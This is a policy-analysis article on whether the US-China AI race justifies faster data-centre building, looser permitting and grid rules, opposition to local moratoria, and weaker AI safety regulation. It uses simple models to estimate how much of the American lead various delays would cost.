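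This can be sound reasoning even in a gradual contest. Suppose that a missing unit of capacity costs a company $3 in lost profit, and an idle unit costs it $1. The next unit is worth building if its chance p of being needed satisfies

3p > 1 − p, or p > 25%

If a shortage would cost a company sufficiently more than idle capacity, it should keep building even when the next unit will probably stand idle. A surplus in 2028 would therefore not prove that building in 2026 was a mistake. However, executives have not published figures comparing the two costs, and they have an interest in reassuring shareholders that the money is well spent.

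The argument is weaker for the industry as a whole. If four companies each build to serve the same customer, three of them end up with idle capacity. Part of the profit each company fears losing would go to a competitor instead, so that part isn't a loss to the economy.

Elly Rostoum of CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, applies this argument to countries. She worries more about failing to keep up with demand than about a bubble, and wants governments to treat computing infrastructure as a strategic asset like energy reserves. A country loses something if its companies run short of computing power while a rival's do not. But China is shorter of chips than the United States, so an American shortage would not automatically give China the lead.

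Some in finance fear the opposite mistake, building too quickly. The investment bank Jefferies has warned that the boom will most likely destroy a massive amount of American capital (Shontell, 2026, *Alphabet’s chief investment officer responds to Jefferies warning*). In *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* (Ma, 2026), a Wall Street veteran welcomes limits on the pace of building as "healthy for the durability of the AI boom". Slower building would give companies more time to learn what customers will pay for, the benefit Dixit and Pindyck described.

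### What would remain after a bust

If the four companies split all their 2026 spending the way Google splits its infrastructure spending, about $475 billion would go into equipment with a six-year life and $255 billion into data centres. Both figures are rough and probably too high, because about a third of Amazon's third-quarter spending was outside its cloud business.

The chips would survive a bust. Shareholders and lenders would take the losses, and those who bought or rented the equipment cheaply, such as universities and new AI companies, would gain. Similarly, after the telecoms crash of 2001, later internet companies used fibre-optic cable that bankrupt firms had laid. But fibre stayed useful for decades, while cheap AI chips would have only a few years before they became too inefficient to justify the cost of their electricity. Buildings, cooling systems and grid connections would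 last longer, and a later generation of chips could use them. Substations and power lines could also serve factories or homes if they were built where people needed them.

If the AI boom ended in a crash, the United States would at first lose less than the companies. The chips would stay in American data centres whichever firm went bankrupt, and export controls would still limit who else could buy them, although a glut of used chips would make smuggling cheaper. The American lead would be harder to maintain afterwards. Chips less than a year old make up more than half of the world's AI compute, so a country whose lenders refused to finance new ones could lose much of its share within two or three years. The crash might therefore leave the United States with less compute, relative to China, than slower spending that investors were willing to continue.

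## The race argument in permits for data centres and power

A company that can pay for a data centre still needs permission to build it and electricity to run it. American officials have often cited competition with China as a reason to speed up both. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Powering America's AI Future*, Babin told a House hearing that without data centres and power lines the United States would fall behind China in economic growth and AI research. The argument justifies faster permits only if permits are holding up construction.

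### The July 2025 order

President Trump signed his main order on the subject, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, on 23 July 2025. Its stated purpose is to "vault the United States further into the lead" in technologies essential to security and prosperity. The accompanying AI Action Plan, "Winning the Race", refers to China and a race, but the order itself mentions neither. *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order to Facilitate Data Center Development* (2025), a guide to the order by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, quotes the plan's claim that environmental permitting and other rules make it "almost impossible to build this infrastructure" fast enough.

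The order covers AI data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new electricity, and the things they depend on, such as power lines, gas pipelines, transformers and chip factories. A project qualifies for help in any of four ways:

- its sponsor commits at least $500 million
- it adds more than 100 megawatts of demand
- it protects national security
- the secretary of defence, the interior, commerce or energy designates it

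Any data centre large enough to meet the order's definition also passes the 100-megawatt test. Including chips, it would cost about $3 billion at current prices, so the $500 million threshold matters mostly for suppliers, such as a transformer factory that uses little power. The order lists gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment among the power sources it helps, but leaves out wind and solar farms, which are often quicker to build.

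Two provisions limit review under the National Environmental Policy Act, the 1970 law that makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them. Agencies had ten days to list their existing categorical exclusions, which let types of project that normally do little harm skip detailed study. The White House's environmental council was to help them create new exclusions for data centres.

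Under the other provision, a federal loan or grant does not count as a major federal action if the agency has little control over how the developer uses the money. The order presumes that the agency has little control whenever federal aid covers less than half of a project's cost. A $1.4 billion federal loan for a $3 billion data centre would therefore not normally trigger a review, though the project could still need one for another reason, such as a lease of federal land.

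Most of the remaining provisions tell agencies to look for ways to move faster:

| Provision | What agencies are to do | What limits the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Financial support | Offer loans, grants, tax incentives or agreements to buy a project's output | Congress has to provide the money |
| Federal permitting dashboard | Publish a timetable for each project's federal reviews and speed them up | Data storage projects were already eligible |
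| Pollution rules | Rewrite regulations under the air, water and toxic-waste laws | Rewriting takes a long time, and opponents can sue |
| Contaminated land | Identify old industrial sites that developers could reuse | Developers still have to want the sites |
| Wetlands | Consider a general permit for data centre work | An existing permit already covers some sites that destroy less than half an acre |
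| Endangered species | Consult once about ten years of common construction work | Covers sites that the Interior and Energy departments identify |
| Federal land | Offer sites, including some on military bases | Most developers build on private land |

The order also revoked President Biden's order of 14 January 2025, "Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure". Biden had offered federal land for AI data centres too, but he wanted developers to bring enough new clean power to supply them. Both presidents justified building data centres by citing American leadership in AI, but they disagreed about what to ask of developers in return.

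Agencies acted quickly on some of the order's provisions. The Energy Department had begun looking for sites before the order, and in July 2025 it chose four, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee. That September the Environmental Protection Agency announced plans to let developers start building before they had an air permit, as long as they built only the parts of a site that emit nothing. But Beveridge & Diamond warned that many provisions would have no practical effect until agencies changed their regulations.

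State agencies issue most air permits, which further limits what a president can speed up. Hawking (2026) reports in *Texas Lifts Short-Lived Data Center Moratorium Despite Clear Public Opposition* that a Texas agency approved a $24 billion SpaceX data centre in November 2026. The project includes its own gas-fired power plant, with 35 turbines producing about 750 megawatts.

### Connecting data centres to the grid

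The federal government has more authority over high-voltage transmission, which the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates in most of the country. In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC to consider a national rule for connecting "large loads", meaning users of more than 20 megawatts. Under the main proposals in FERC's *Docket No. RM26-4-000*, users willing to cut their consumption when the grid is under strain might get their connection studies done within 60 days, and large users might have to pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they need.

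Two months later FERC told PJM, which runs the grid in the mid-Atlantic states and parts of the Midwest, to make it easier to build data centres beside power plants. According to Mondaq's *FERC clears the way for co-location*, Commissioner David Rosner wrote that saying no to innovation was "not a winning strategy", whether the aim was to win the AI race, bring back manufacturing or keep energy affordable. The order would make sense without the race, since it was only one of his reasons.

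On 18 June 2026, FERC sent separate orders to six regional grid operators, telling each to defend its rules for large loads or explain how it would improve them. It did this instead of issuing the national rule that the Energy Department wanted (Goldberg, *FERC Orders Revisions Of Data Center Grid Access Policies*, 2026). Linklaters' *FERC orders data center integration reforms* (2026) reports that the chairman, Laura Swett, thought this would be faster than writing a national rule. The orders changed no grid rules by themselves (Foley & Lardner, *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*, 2026). But Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to find them, calling this "a statement of duty" (Howland, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*, 2026).

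FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) addressed to PJM suggests 50 megawatts as the threshold for a large load. It asks for clear application procedures, a cheaper or faster service for flexible users, and standard agreements that keep other customers from paying for upgrades. Much of the order is therefore about fairness, although Wright gave speed as the main reason for acting.

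The operators had until 17 August to respond but could ask for a delay until 16 November, according to the National Law Review. In August PJM proposed a system, starting in June 2027, for cutting power during shortages to new large loads that had not brought matching new generation, according to POWER Magazine. FERC rejected most of the plan on 9 October, finding that it intruded on states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

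On 16 November the operators filed new proposals. *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (Patel, 2026) describes a different plan from each of the five. PJM proposed studying large users and new power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Others focused on flexible use, customers who bring their own power, or clearer costs. More than a year after Wright's request, the country still has no national rule, though FERC could yet write one.

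Most of Texas is on its own grid, which these orders don't cover. The grid's operator, ERCOT, used to study each connection request separately, which caused long delays. In June 2026 state regulators approved a change to batch studies for requests of 75 megawatts or more. ERCOT expects to accept applications for the next batch in the summer of 2027.

### Bills in Congress

Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, wanted Congress to pass a permitting bill for power plants, pipelines and transmission lines by the summer of 2026. He promised to "reform the process, not the standard" (Mackie, 2026, *Guthrie Pushes Summer Timeline for Bipartisan Permitting Reform*). Projects would be reviewed faster but would still have to meet the same environmental limits.

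Guthrie's committee agreed more easily on who should pay for the electricity system. It unanimously approved the Ratepayer Protection Act (Amelia Davidson, 2026, *Messaging on data centers is hard. This committee offers a safe space*). The bill would require states to consider a rule making large users pay the full cost of the new generation and transmission they need. E&E News' *Data center energy bill hits speed bump* notes that state regulators could still reject the rule. Google and Microsoft support the bill, which suggests they expect to be able to afford its terms.

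In September the committee also held a hearing on a bill to make data centres pay for their water and for upgrades to the water system. Neither bill would speed up permits, but they might speed up construction if they made people more willing to have a data centre nearby.

### What holds construction up

A data centre needs several things that a developer can pursue at once, including permits, a grid connection and electrical equipment. The time before it can open is then roughly the longest of these waits:

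time to open = the largest of (permits, grid connection, equipment, construction)

Suppose that permits take 12 months, construction 24, a transformer 36 and the grid connection 48, and that all four start at the same time. Abolishing the permits would save no time, because the grid connection would still take 48 months. Removing the wait for the grid connection would save 12 months, because the transformer would still take 36. Permits matter more if the developer cannot order equipment or start building without them, because the wait for permits then adds to the time those steps take.

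The available figures cover different places and parts of the process, so they give only a rough ranking:

| Cause of delay | Typical wait or extent | Who could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Federal environmental review | Legal limits of one year for a short review and two for a full one, and many private sites need neither | Federal agencies and Congress |
| Grid connection study | One year under PJM's November proposal, before any construction | Grid operators, FERC and the states |
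| New transmission lines | Four to eight years in advanced economies | Governments, landowners and courts |
| Large transformers | Up to four years, according to the International Energy Agency in 2025 | Manufacturers |
| Large gas turbines | Several years for new orders in 2025 | Manufacturers |
| Local refusal | Moratoria or bans in more than 300 communities | Local governments |

The federal reviews that the July order shortens are probably not the main obstacle for a data centre on private land. The order could help more with the power lines and pipelines that supply the data centre. Guthrie says permitting delays energy projects for "five to ten years", according to the Ripon Society's *E&C Chairman Guthrie Warns Without Permitting Reform America Will Lose* (2026). He didn't separate delays caused by federal reviews from those caused by state decisions, lawsuits or equipment shortages,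 but the figure is similar to the time a transmission line takes.

PJM is also short of generating capacity. It expects peak demand to grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, 30 of them from data centres. FERC (2026) reports that PJM's auction for power supplies in 2027–28 fell 6.6 gigawatts short of what it needs for reliability. PJM has opened a fast track for up to ten new power plants a year in 2026 and 2027, each of at least 250 megawatts, according to Data Center Frontier's *PJM’s New Data Center Power Equation*. Twenty plants of the minimum size would supply 5 gigawatts, less than the shortfall, but larger plants could cover it.

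The length of a queue is poor evidence of how much construction it delays. Before the Texas governor's pause in September, ERCOT was considering 474 gigawatts of requests, about five times the state's record demand. At the usual ratio of computing to cooling, data centres on that scale would cost some $14 trillion, nearly 20 times what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend in 2026. Most of the sites will never be built. Developers often apply in several places and build in one, so clearing speculative requests out of the queue might help serious projects more than shortening reviews would.

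Companies that generate their own power to avoid waiting for a grid connection have to find turbines and get an air permit, so permits can become the main obstacle for the firms in the greatest hurry. Texas, for example, could have delayed SpaceX's project by refusing its turbine permit. Even so, permits had not stopped the American data-centre boom by late 2026, since the largest companies raised their spending plans during the year.

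### The opposition of 2026

In July 2026 New York became the first state to halt permits for large data centres. By September more than 300 communities in 44 states, including one in five counties in Georgia, had adopted moratoria or bans, according to *Trump-Xi summit underscores risk of outright data center bans* (2026), a Roll Call opinion article by two former senators who oppose such restrictions. The number of communities doesn't indicate how much construction they blocked, because many may never have had a serious proposal.

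The halts and proposed halts differ in how they would end, which largely determines how long they would last:

| Halt | Status | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| New York's halt on permits for large sites | Began in July 2026 | After one year |
| Texas governor's pause on approvals | Began in September 2026 | Ended in November 2026 |
| National bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | Introduced in March 2026 | When Congress passes a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI |
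| Representative Frank Pallone's call for a national halt | Made in June 2026 | When there is a way to protect air, water and power bills |
| Senator Josh Hawley's call for a national halt | Made in November 2026 | When Congress guarantees that electricity rates will not rise |

Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez want to use a moratorium on data centres as leverage over AI. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) quotes their condition for lifting it, a law that "safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence". Their bill would also require that new or upgraded data centres not raise consumers' bills, harm the environment or worsen climate change, according to the Washington Examiner's *Republican AI push hits internal resistance over data centers*. Read strictly, that would rule out nearly any large building with a gas plant, so the details of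 a later law would decide whether the moratorium was temporary in practice.

Pallone, the top Democrat on Guthrie's committee, gave narrower reasons. The Washington Examiner's *Top House Democrat calls for moratorium on data centers* (2026) quotes his concern for "our nation's air, water, and power bills". In the House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *Pallone Calls for National AI Data Center Moratorium at Energy Subcommittee Markup* (2026), he called the committee's bills useful but far from sufficient. Siegel (2026) reports in *Pallone plots data center crackdown* that by July Pallone was preparing to pursue a halt if Democrats won the House.

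Josh Hawley of Missouri was the first Republican senator to back a national moratorium on data centres, according to a Washington Examiner story on VoteWiser's *Josh Hawley* page. He had earlier sponsored the GRID Act with Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) explains that the act would require data centres to have their own power source so that other customers do not pay their costs.

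In the November midterms, Democrats won a large majority in the House and took control of the Senate, and voters approved local limits on data centres. How much data centres affected the national result is unclear. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott had already imposed a pause but lost to Gina Hinojosa, who promised a moratorium. In Michigan, Mike Rogers, a Republican who backed a moratorium, lost his Senate race.

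Abbott's pause was also weaker than it sounded. Hawking reports that an automated system kept issuing construction permits for a month after the announcement, including permits for 17 data centres, which the state then suspended. After the election, Abbott's office directed the state's environmental agency to resume approvals. Hinojosa has promised a halt when she takes office in January, so developers have until then to get permits. An expected moratorium can therefore speed up applications in the short run.

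On 17 November a group of current and newly elected House Democrats urged Congress to pass the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill. President Trump could veto it. He has said that communities that refuse data centres "want to end up being backwards and poor".

The PJM figures support the objection about bills most strongly. When power is scarce, its price rises for everyone, and data centres account for almost all the expected growth in demand. Data centres can also leave other customers paying for new lines if a project uses less power than planned or never opens. The utility AES Ohio expects new demand by 2032 to nearly triple its current peak, and somebody would have to pay for any equipment built for demand that did not come. Rules that charge large users for their own upgrades address this directly, without halting new data centres.

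Water is a more local problem. The former senators Saxby Chambliss and Kent Conrad write that newer data centres recycle their cooling water, which can cut fresh water use by up to 70%. They add that one of Microsoft's newest data centres uses about as much water in a year as a restaurant. Those are favourable examples, and older or differently cooled sites use much more. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's claim that "data centers don't use water" is wrong.

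The objection about air pollution is partly a result of haste. A company that runs its own gas turbines instead of waiting for a grid connection exposes people nearby to the exhaust. Waiting would move much of that pollution elsewhere, or avoid it if the new supply were clean.

### The reply that halts help China

Chambliss, a Georgia Republican, and Conrad, a North Dakota Democrat, call outright bans on data centres an "existential threat" to American competitiveness and national security. They argue that a ban does not stop anyone from building AI, and that the community loses the jobs and tax revenue. But if the data centre moves to another American county, the loss is local and the country's compute is unchanged. A ban harms national security only if the project moves abroad or is never built.

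Guthrie makes the national argument more clearly by comparing data centres to nineteenth-century railways. He says that if China had built a railway from Shanghai to Beijing and America had built none, it would hardly have affected Americans, but Chinese data centres affect them "tremendously". Patteson and Merino (2026) report in *Daily on Energy* that his spokesperson said a moratorium risked "slowing innovation", and that he was still firmly opposed to one in mid-November. Some Democrats agree with him, including Senator John Fetterman, who called the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposal "China First".

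The race argument has also led Guthrie to question where opposition to data centres comes from. The Washington Times (2026) quotes his warning that entities backed by the Chinese Communist Party may be trying to influence decisions about American data centres. The newspaper cites a network funded by Neville Roy Singham, a businessman in Shanghai who denies working at the party's direction. Foreign money could amplify a campaign, but opposition in hundreds of communities has obvious domestic causes, and Guthrie accepts that many constituents have legitimate concerns.

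Guthrie also wants local communities to keep their say over where projects go. He told the Ripon Society, a Republican policy group, that Washington should not overrule Bowling Green, a city in his own state, about a data centre. Federal permitting reform would then leave local refusal as an obstacle. If the United States really could lose everything through a few months of delay, a city council veto would be difficult to justify. His position makes more sense if the lead is valuable but the country can do without some sites.

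In China, neighbours have much less power in the process and few ways to stop a project once officials want it. Beijing designated eight national computing hubs in 2022, including one in Inner Mongolia, and local governments in these hubs compete to attract companies. They control the land and can often arrange the power supply too. Large projects still need an energy review before construction, and the central government sets efficiency standards.

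China's system approves data centres faster, but it can also produce the wrong ones. Chinese local governments and investors rushed to build data centres, and by early 2025 many of these stood largely unused, some because they were in poor locations or had unsuitable chips. American companies would not gain much from copying a system that approves more sites than it has chips to fill.

### What a year's delay would cost

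Suppose the United States has 10 units of compute and China has 1, and both normally double in a year. After a year they would have 20 and 2, still a ratio of 10 to 1. If a halt kept the United States from adding any compute that year, it would have 10 units to China's 2, and the ratio would fall to 5 to 1.

Real halts would block only part of the building, and some of what they blocked would move. Let f be the share of a year's American growth that a halt blocks, and m the share of the blocked building that moves to another state or to an American-owned site abroad. The United States then ends the year with 20 − 10f(1 − m) units, and the ratio is

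R = 10 − 5f(1 − m)

If training compute grows fivefold a year, and the largest training runs shrink in proportion to national compute, a fall in the ratio from 10 to R shortens the lead by ln(10 / R) / ln 5 years.

| Halt lasting one year | f | m | Ratio afterwards | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete national freeze, nothing moves | 100% | 0 | 5 to 1 | 5 months |
| Complete national freeze, half moves abroad | 100% | 50% | 7.5 to 1 | 2 months |
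| Halt in states with a fifth of new building, nothing moves | 20% | 0 | 9 to 1 | 3 to 4 weeks |
| The same halt, with four-fifths moving elsewhere | 20% | 80% | 9.8 to 1 | 5 days |

A complete freeze would set American models back five months, which is most of the lead of about seven months they have held over Chinese ones. The delay would be 12 months if training compute were only doubling each year. A halt in a few states would cause very little delay, even if no construction moved elsewhere. Guthrie's warning is therefore reasonable about a national moratorium, but Chambliss and Conrad go too far in applying it to bans by individual counties.

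Even a national halt on new sites would not stop American compute from growing, because owners could put newer chips, which do more work per watt, into existing buildings. Frontier labs could also protect their largest training runs by outbidding other customers for chips already running. A large American data centre takes about two years from approval to running chips, so a halt only on new approvals would have most of its effect two years later.

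China might not double its compute either. Chambliss and Conrad cite a forecast that its data centre capacity will double by 2030. Doubling in four years would mean growth of about 19% a year. The forecast is for electrical capacity, and compute would grow faster with better chips. If China's compute grew by half in the year of an American freeze, the ratio of American to Chinese compute would still be 6.7 to 1.

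The greater danger is that chips meant for American data centres go to China. If a freeze left 10 units' worth of chips with no American data centre to go into and China obtained a tenth of them, it would have 3 units, and the ratio of American to Chinese compute would fall to 3.3 to 1. American-owned sites in allied countries would at least keep the chips under American ownership. A national moratorium would therefore do much less harm with strict export controls than without them.

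On the winner-take-all view, the loss depends on when the halt comes. Five months might decide the outcome if they fell just as AI began to automate AI research, so a believer in all four premises should fear a complete freeze. But a leader with five times its rival's compute would still be ahead, and if leads grow by themselves, it could still pull away from that smaller lead. A believer who also thinks that hurried AI could cause a catastrophe has a reason to prefer a joint halt. If China stopped building for the same year, the compute ratio would stay at 10 to 1.

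On the gradual view, much of the loss could be temporary. Suppose that after the freeze each country adds a fixed amount every year instead of doubling, 10 units for the United States and 1 for China. The US-to-China ratio rises from 5 to 6.7 after one year and 7.5 after two, and continues back towards 10. If both kept doubling, the ratio would stay at 5 until the United States grew faster than China again, which it might do for a while by building the projects it had postponed.

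The remaining cost of a halt is mostly money. In the Carnegie Endowment's model, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American site $543 million. At that rate, a halt that delayed 10 gigawatts by a year would cost about $54 billion. A legislature can weigh that cost against higher electricity bills and dirtier air, and can consider whether charging developers for the damage would give the same protection without the delay.

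## The race argument in AI regulation

Announcing a Senate hearing in 2025, Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China in AI was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". This is a common argument against AI safety laws, and it has four premises:

- the law would slow AI development
- the delay would be long enough to matter
- China would not slow down too
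- the United States could not regain the lead it lost

If the competition is gradual, the last premise is false, and delay is a disadvantage to weigh against the harm the law prevents. The other three premises can be true in either kind of competition, depending on the law and on what China does.

### How much time a rule costs

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that safety legislation might add 1 to 2% to the cost of training a model. At 2%, a country with ten times its rival's compute would train as if it had about 9.8 times as much. If training compute grows fivefold a year, this shortens the lead by ln(10 / 9.8) / ln 5 years, or about five days. If it grows 2.5-fold a year, the lead shrinks by about eight days.

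A rule that makes companies wait can cost much more. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help to build the next one. Researchers would keep working with their older models in the meantime. If the wait is w and the new model would make research k times as fast, the delay is

w × (1 − 1/k)

| Rule | Time the leader loses |
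|---|---|
| Tests and paperwork that add 2% to training costs | 5 to 8 days |
| 30 days of government access before release | Up to 30 days for customers, none for research |
| 90-day wait, if the new model would double the speed of research | 45 days each time |
| 90-day wait, if it would make research ten times as fast | 81 days each time |
| One-year national pause | 12 months |

A five-day delay hardly matters to a country with a seven-month lead, but three 81-day delays would use up the whole lead. The second premise therefore holds for a long pause that only one country observes, but not for ordinary testing laws. A delay also loses more progress as AI takes over more of the research, which is when supporters of delay most want it.

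A government's own procedures can delay its use of AI more than a safety law would. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin says that the American military can take over 12 months to certify a model for classified work. He cites reports that planners of recent operations against Iran used a version of Claude that was 20 months old. If so, a safety law that delayed the newest model by a week would not have affected them.

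### Abiri's case against deregulation

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the policy of dropping safety oversight to win the AI race. He argues that this policy makes sense only if the lead will last, oversight slows companies substantially, and getting ahead without safeguards makes a country safer overall.

The last condition is Abiri's main addition to the debate. A country could win the race and still be less safe, because the models it rushed out would also help hackers and propagandists, and later perhaps people who want to make biological weapons. Eventually its own companies might build systems that nobody could control. If every country drops its rules for fear of the others, all of them face these dangers. Abiri calls this "mutually assured deregulation".

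Abiri's evidence that oversight is a light burden comes mostly from other industries. Britain's financial regulator runs a "sandbox", a supervised trial scheme for new products, which cut the time to get authorisation by 40%. In the United States, the median review of a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. These cases show that a regulator can become faster, but a ten-month review of every AI model would still take longer than the American lead. How much a rule burdens companies depends on its design, and Abiri accepts that the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened bank regulation after the 2008 financial crisis, added over $50 billion a year to banks' costs.

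### China's rules

In January 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's chief adviser on AI, said that President Biden had "hamstrung" American companies with his order on AI safety without asking whether China would do the same. Since August 2023, China had required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering generative AI to the public. Abiri reports that Baidu had to hold back its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months while regulators assessed it. Most later models passed within weeks, and 346 services had registered by March 2025.

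These rules affect public services more than research, so Baidu could keep improving its model while it waited. Many of them concern political content, which has little to do with the dangers that American safety laws address. Beijing also weakened them before they took effect, dropping a plan to license every service in advance. It probably did so partly to help Chinese companies compete.

China has also slowed its companies by requiring them to get approval to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. Graylin cites remarks by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggesting that Nvidia had not sold any there by the spring of 2026. So China does restrain its companies. But Beijing adopted these measures for its own reasons, and they are weak evidence that it would slow down further if the United States did.

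### Could the United States regain a lost lead?

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls the view behind the fourth premise the "dominance doctrine". Its supporters expect a lead to widen by itself once AI takes over AI research. Anthropic predicted in an early investor presentation that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. By late 2026 this had not happened. OpenAI roughly matched Anthropic's best hacking model within weeks, and Chinese companies did so within months.

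The prediction could still come true once AI research is fully automated. But believers in the dominance doctrine must also assume that the winner can control a superintelligence. People who expect humanity to lose control largely agree with them about how fast AI will advance. If control is the hard part, safety rules are most valuable when a few months' lead might be decisive. The fourth premise is therefore a poor reason to drop those rules unless someone can show that the leader's AI will be safe without them.

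### How the race entered American policy

In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030, and American technology and defence companies took notice. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. Transformer takes this story from the New Yorker and adds that one official later concluded Altman was making a sales pitch.

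The idea soon gained official backing. In 2021 a national commission on AI, led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that the United States was not ready for China's progress. It recommended spending five times as much on military AI and tightening export controls on chipmaking equipment.

The Biden administration announced broad controls on AI chips in October 2022. Transformer, drawing on a report in WIRED, traces the main work on them to a few people who had overlapped at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the White House science office. Jason Matheny had studied existential risk at Oxford and worked for Schmidt's commission. Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan became White House advisers on technology. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* identifies "compute governance", the idea that governments can steer AI by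 controlling the chips it needs, as one of the two main sources of the controls.

Worry about AGI was part of the motive for the controls from the start, but it spread among senior officials mainly after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Many of them came to believe that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly, and would give lasting dominance to whoever had it first. These beliefs better explain why the administration kept tightening the controls than why it first imposed them.

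In early 2025 the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government in place of a patchwork of state laws. It also used the rivalry to argue for looser copyright rules on training data. Transformer counts more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's submission. Google asked the federal government to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic wanted fewer obstacles to building power supplies, but also wanted the government to be able to test powerful models quickly.

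The plan that followed in July opened by saying that the United States was in a race for "global dominance" in AI. It called for fewer regulations, discouraged states from passing AI laws and promised to speed up government purchases of AI.

The Biden and Trump administrations both described AI as a race, but they drew opposite conclusions about chips. Biden's officials wanted to keep chips from China so that it would not reach AGI first. Sacks said winning meant that the world ran on American technology, which is a reason to sell chips abroad. Another Trump adviser, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction. Saying that the United States must win is therefore not, by itself, a reason for any particular policy.

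### Evidence of influence and of belief

The Action Plan gave OpenAI and Google much of what they had asked for. This is only weak evidence that they influenced it, because some of Trump's advisers came from firms that already opposed AI rules. Krishnan had been a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests. According to the website, the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

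Meta funded a group that ran similar advertisements in 2025, and Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a political fund that raised over $100 million. This is good evidence that companies paid to spread the argument, but not that it changed anyone's vote.

People worried about catastrophe also paid for research and staff that shaped the race policy. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks, funded CSET, RAND and a programme that placed AI specialists in government. The foundation is also the main funder of Transformer, which disclosed the connection. Grants and shared employers show that these people had access to officials, but they don't show that officials would have decided differently without them.

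People give better evidence of sincere belief when they sacrifice something for their position. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate, speaking for Anthropic, that the Biden administration he had served in had not acted decisively or quickly enough to protect the American lead. Anthropic had also stopped selling to majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, and lost customers as a result. But it would gain from the chip controls Chhabra recommended.

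It is often impossible to tell whether people make the race argument because they believe it or because they benefit from it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote an influential essay in 2024 arguing that the free world's survival depended on beating China to superintelligence. He then started an investment fund, now worth over $1.5 billion, that buys shares in energy, chip and data centre companies. These investments suggest that he believes his forecast, but they also give him a reason to keep promoting it.

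### Did the race begin as a fiction?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, uses the phrase "the most dangerous fiction" for the idea that China is racing to build superintelligence and use it for lasting dominance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes his conclusion that this idea is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He doesn't deny that Chinese and American companies compete, and he thinks a leader might at some point be able to hold its advantage indefinitely. He fears that China will start racing because Americans insist that it already is.

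Chinese policy documents give him a good deal of support. The AI+ plan does not mention AGI or superintelligence, as Transformer notes in an article based largely on a paper he co-wrote. China's newest five-year plan promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. Beijing's main planning agency compares AI to the steam engine and electricity. The government has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's compute, which a national AGI project would probably do.

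Other Chinese statements are much more competitive. In 2018 President Xi Jinping told officials to occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies, and in April 2025 he called AI a strategic technology and urged them to master advanced chips. The computer scientist Gao Wen wrote in the party newspaper, the People's Daily, that AI was the commanding height of competition between major powers. The chief executive of Alibaba, which is investing $53 billion in AI, has said that AGI is now the company's primary objective.

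This evidence shows real competition, but most of it concerns technological strength in general. It doesn't show a state programme to reach superintelligence first. A secret programme is possible, since outsiders cannot see how Beijing makes decisions, but it would need a great many of the chips China is short of.

China's present aims may also matter less than what it could do if they changed. Graylin, who opposes the race strategy, describes Chinese AI as many companies competing for customers, but accepts that the state can direct them when it sees a vital interest. If AI research began to accelerate sharply, Beijing could change its mind within weeks, and how quickly it could act would depend on the compute it had by then. Anthropic therefore treats the American lead in compute as something to protect now. This argument is a good reply to anyone who would ignore China because it isn't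 yet racing, but it supports export controls much more directly than it supports weaker safety rules.

### State laws and federal control

The race argument has not persuaded Congress to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules as part of a budget bill, and supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China. The Senate removed the moratorium in July by 99 votes to 1. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. His executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so its effect depends on judges and on how much states need the money.

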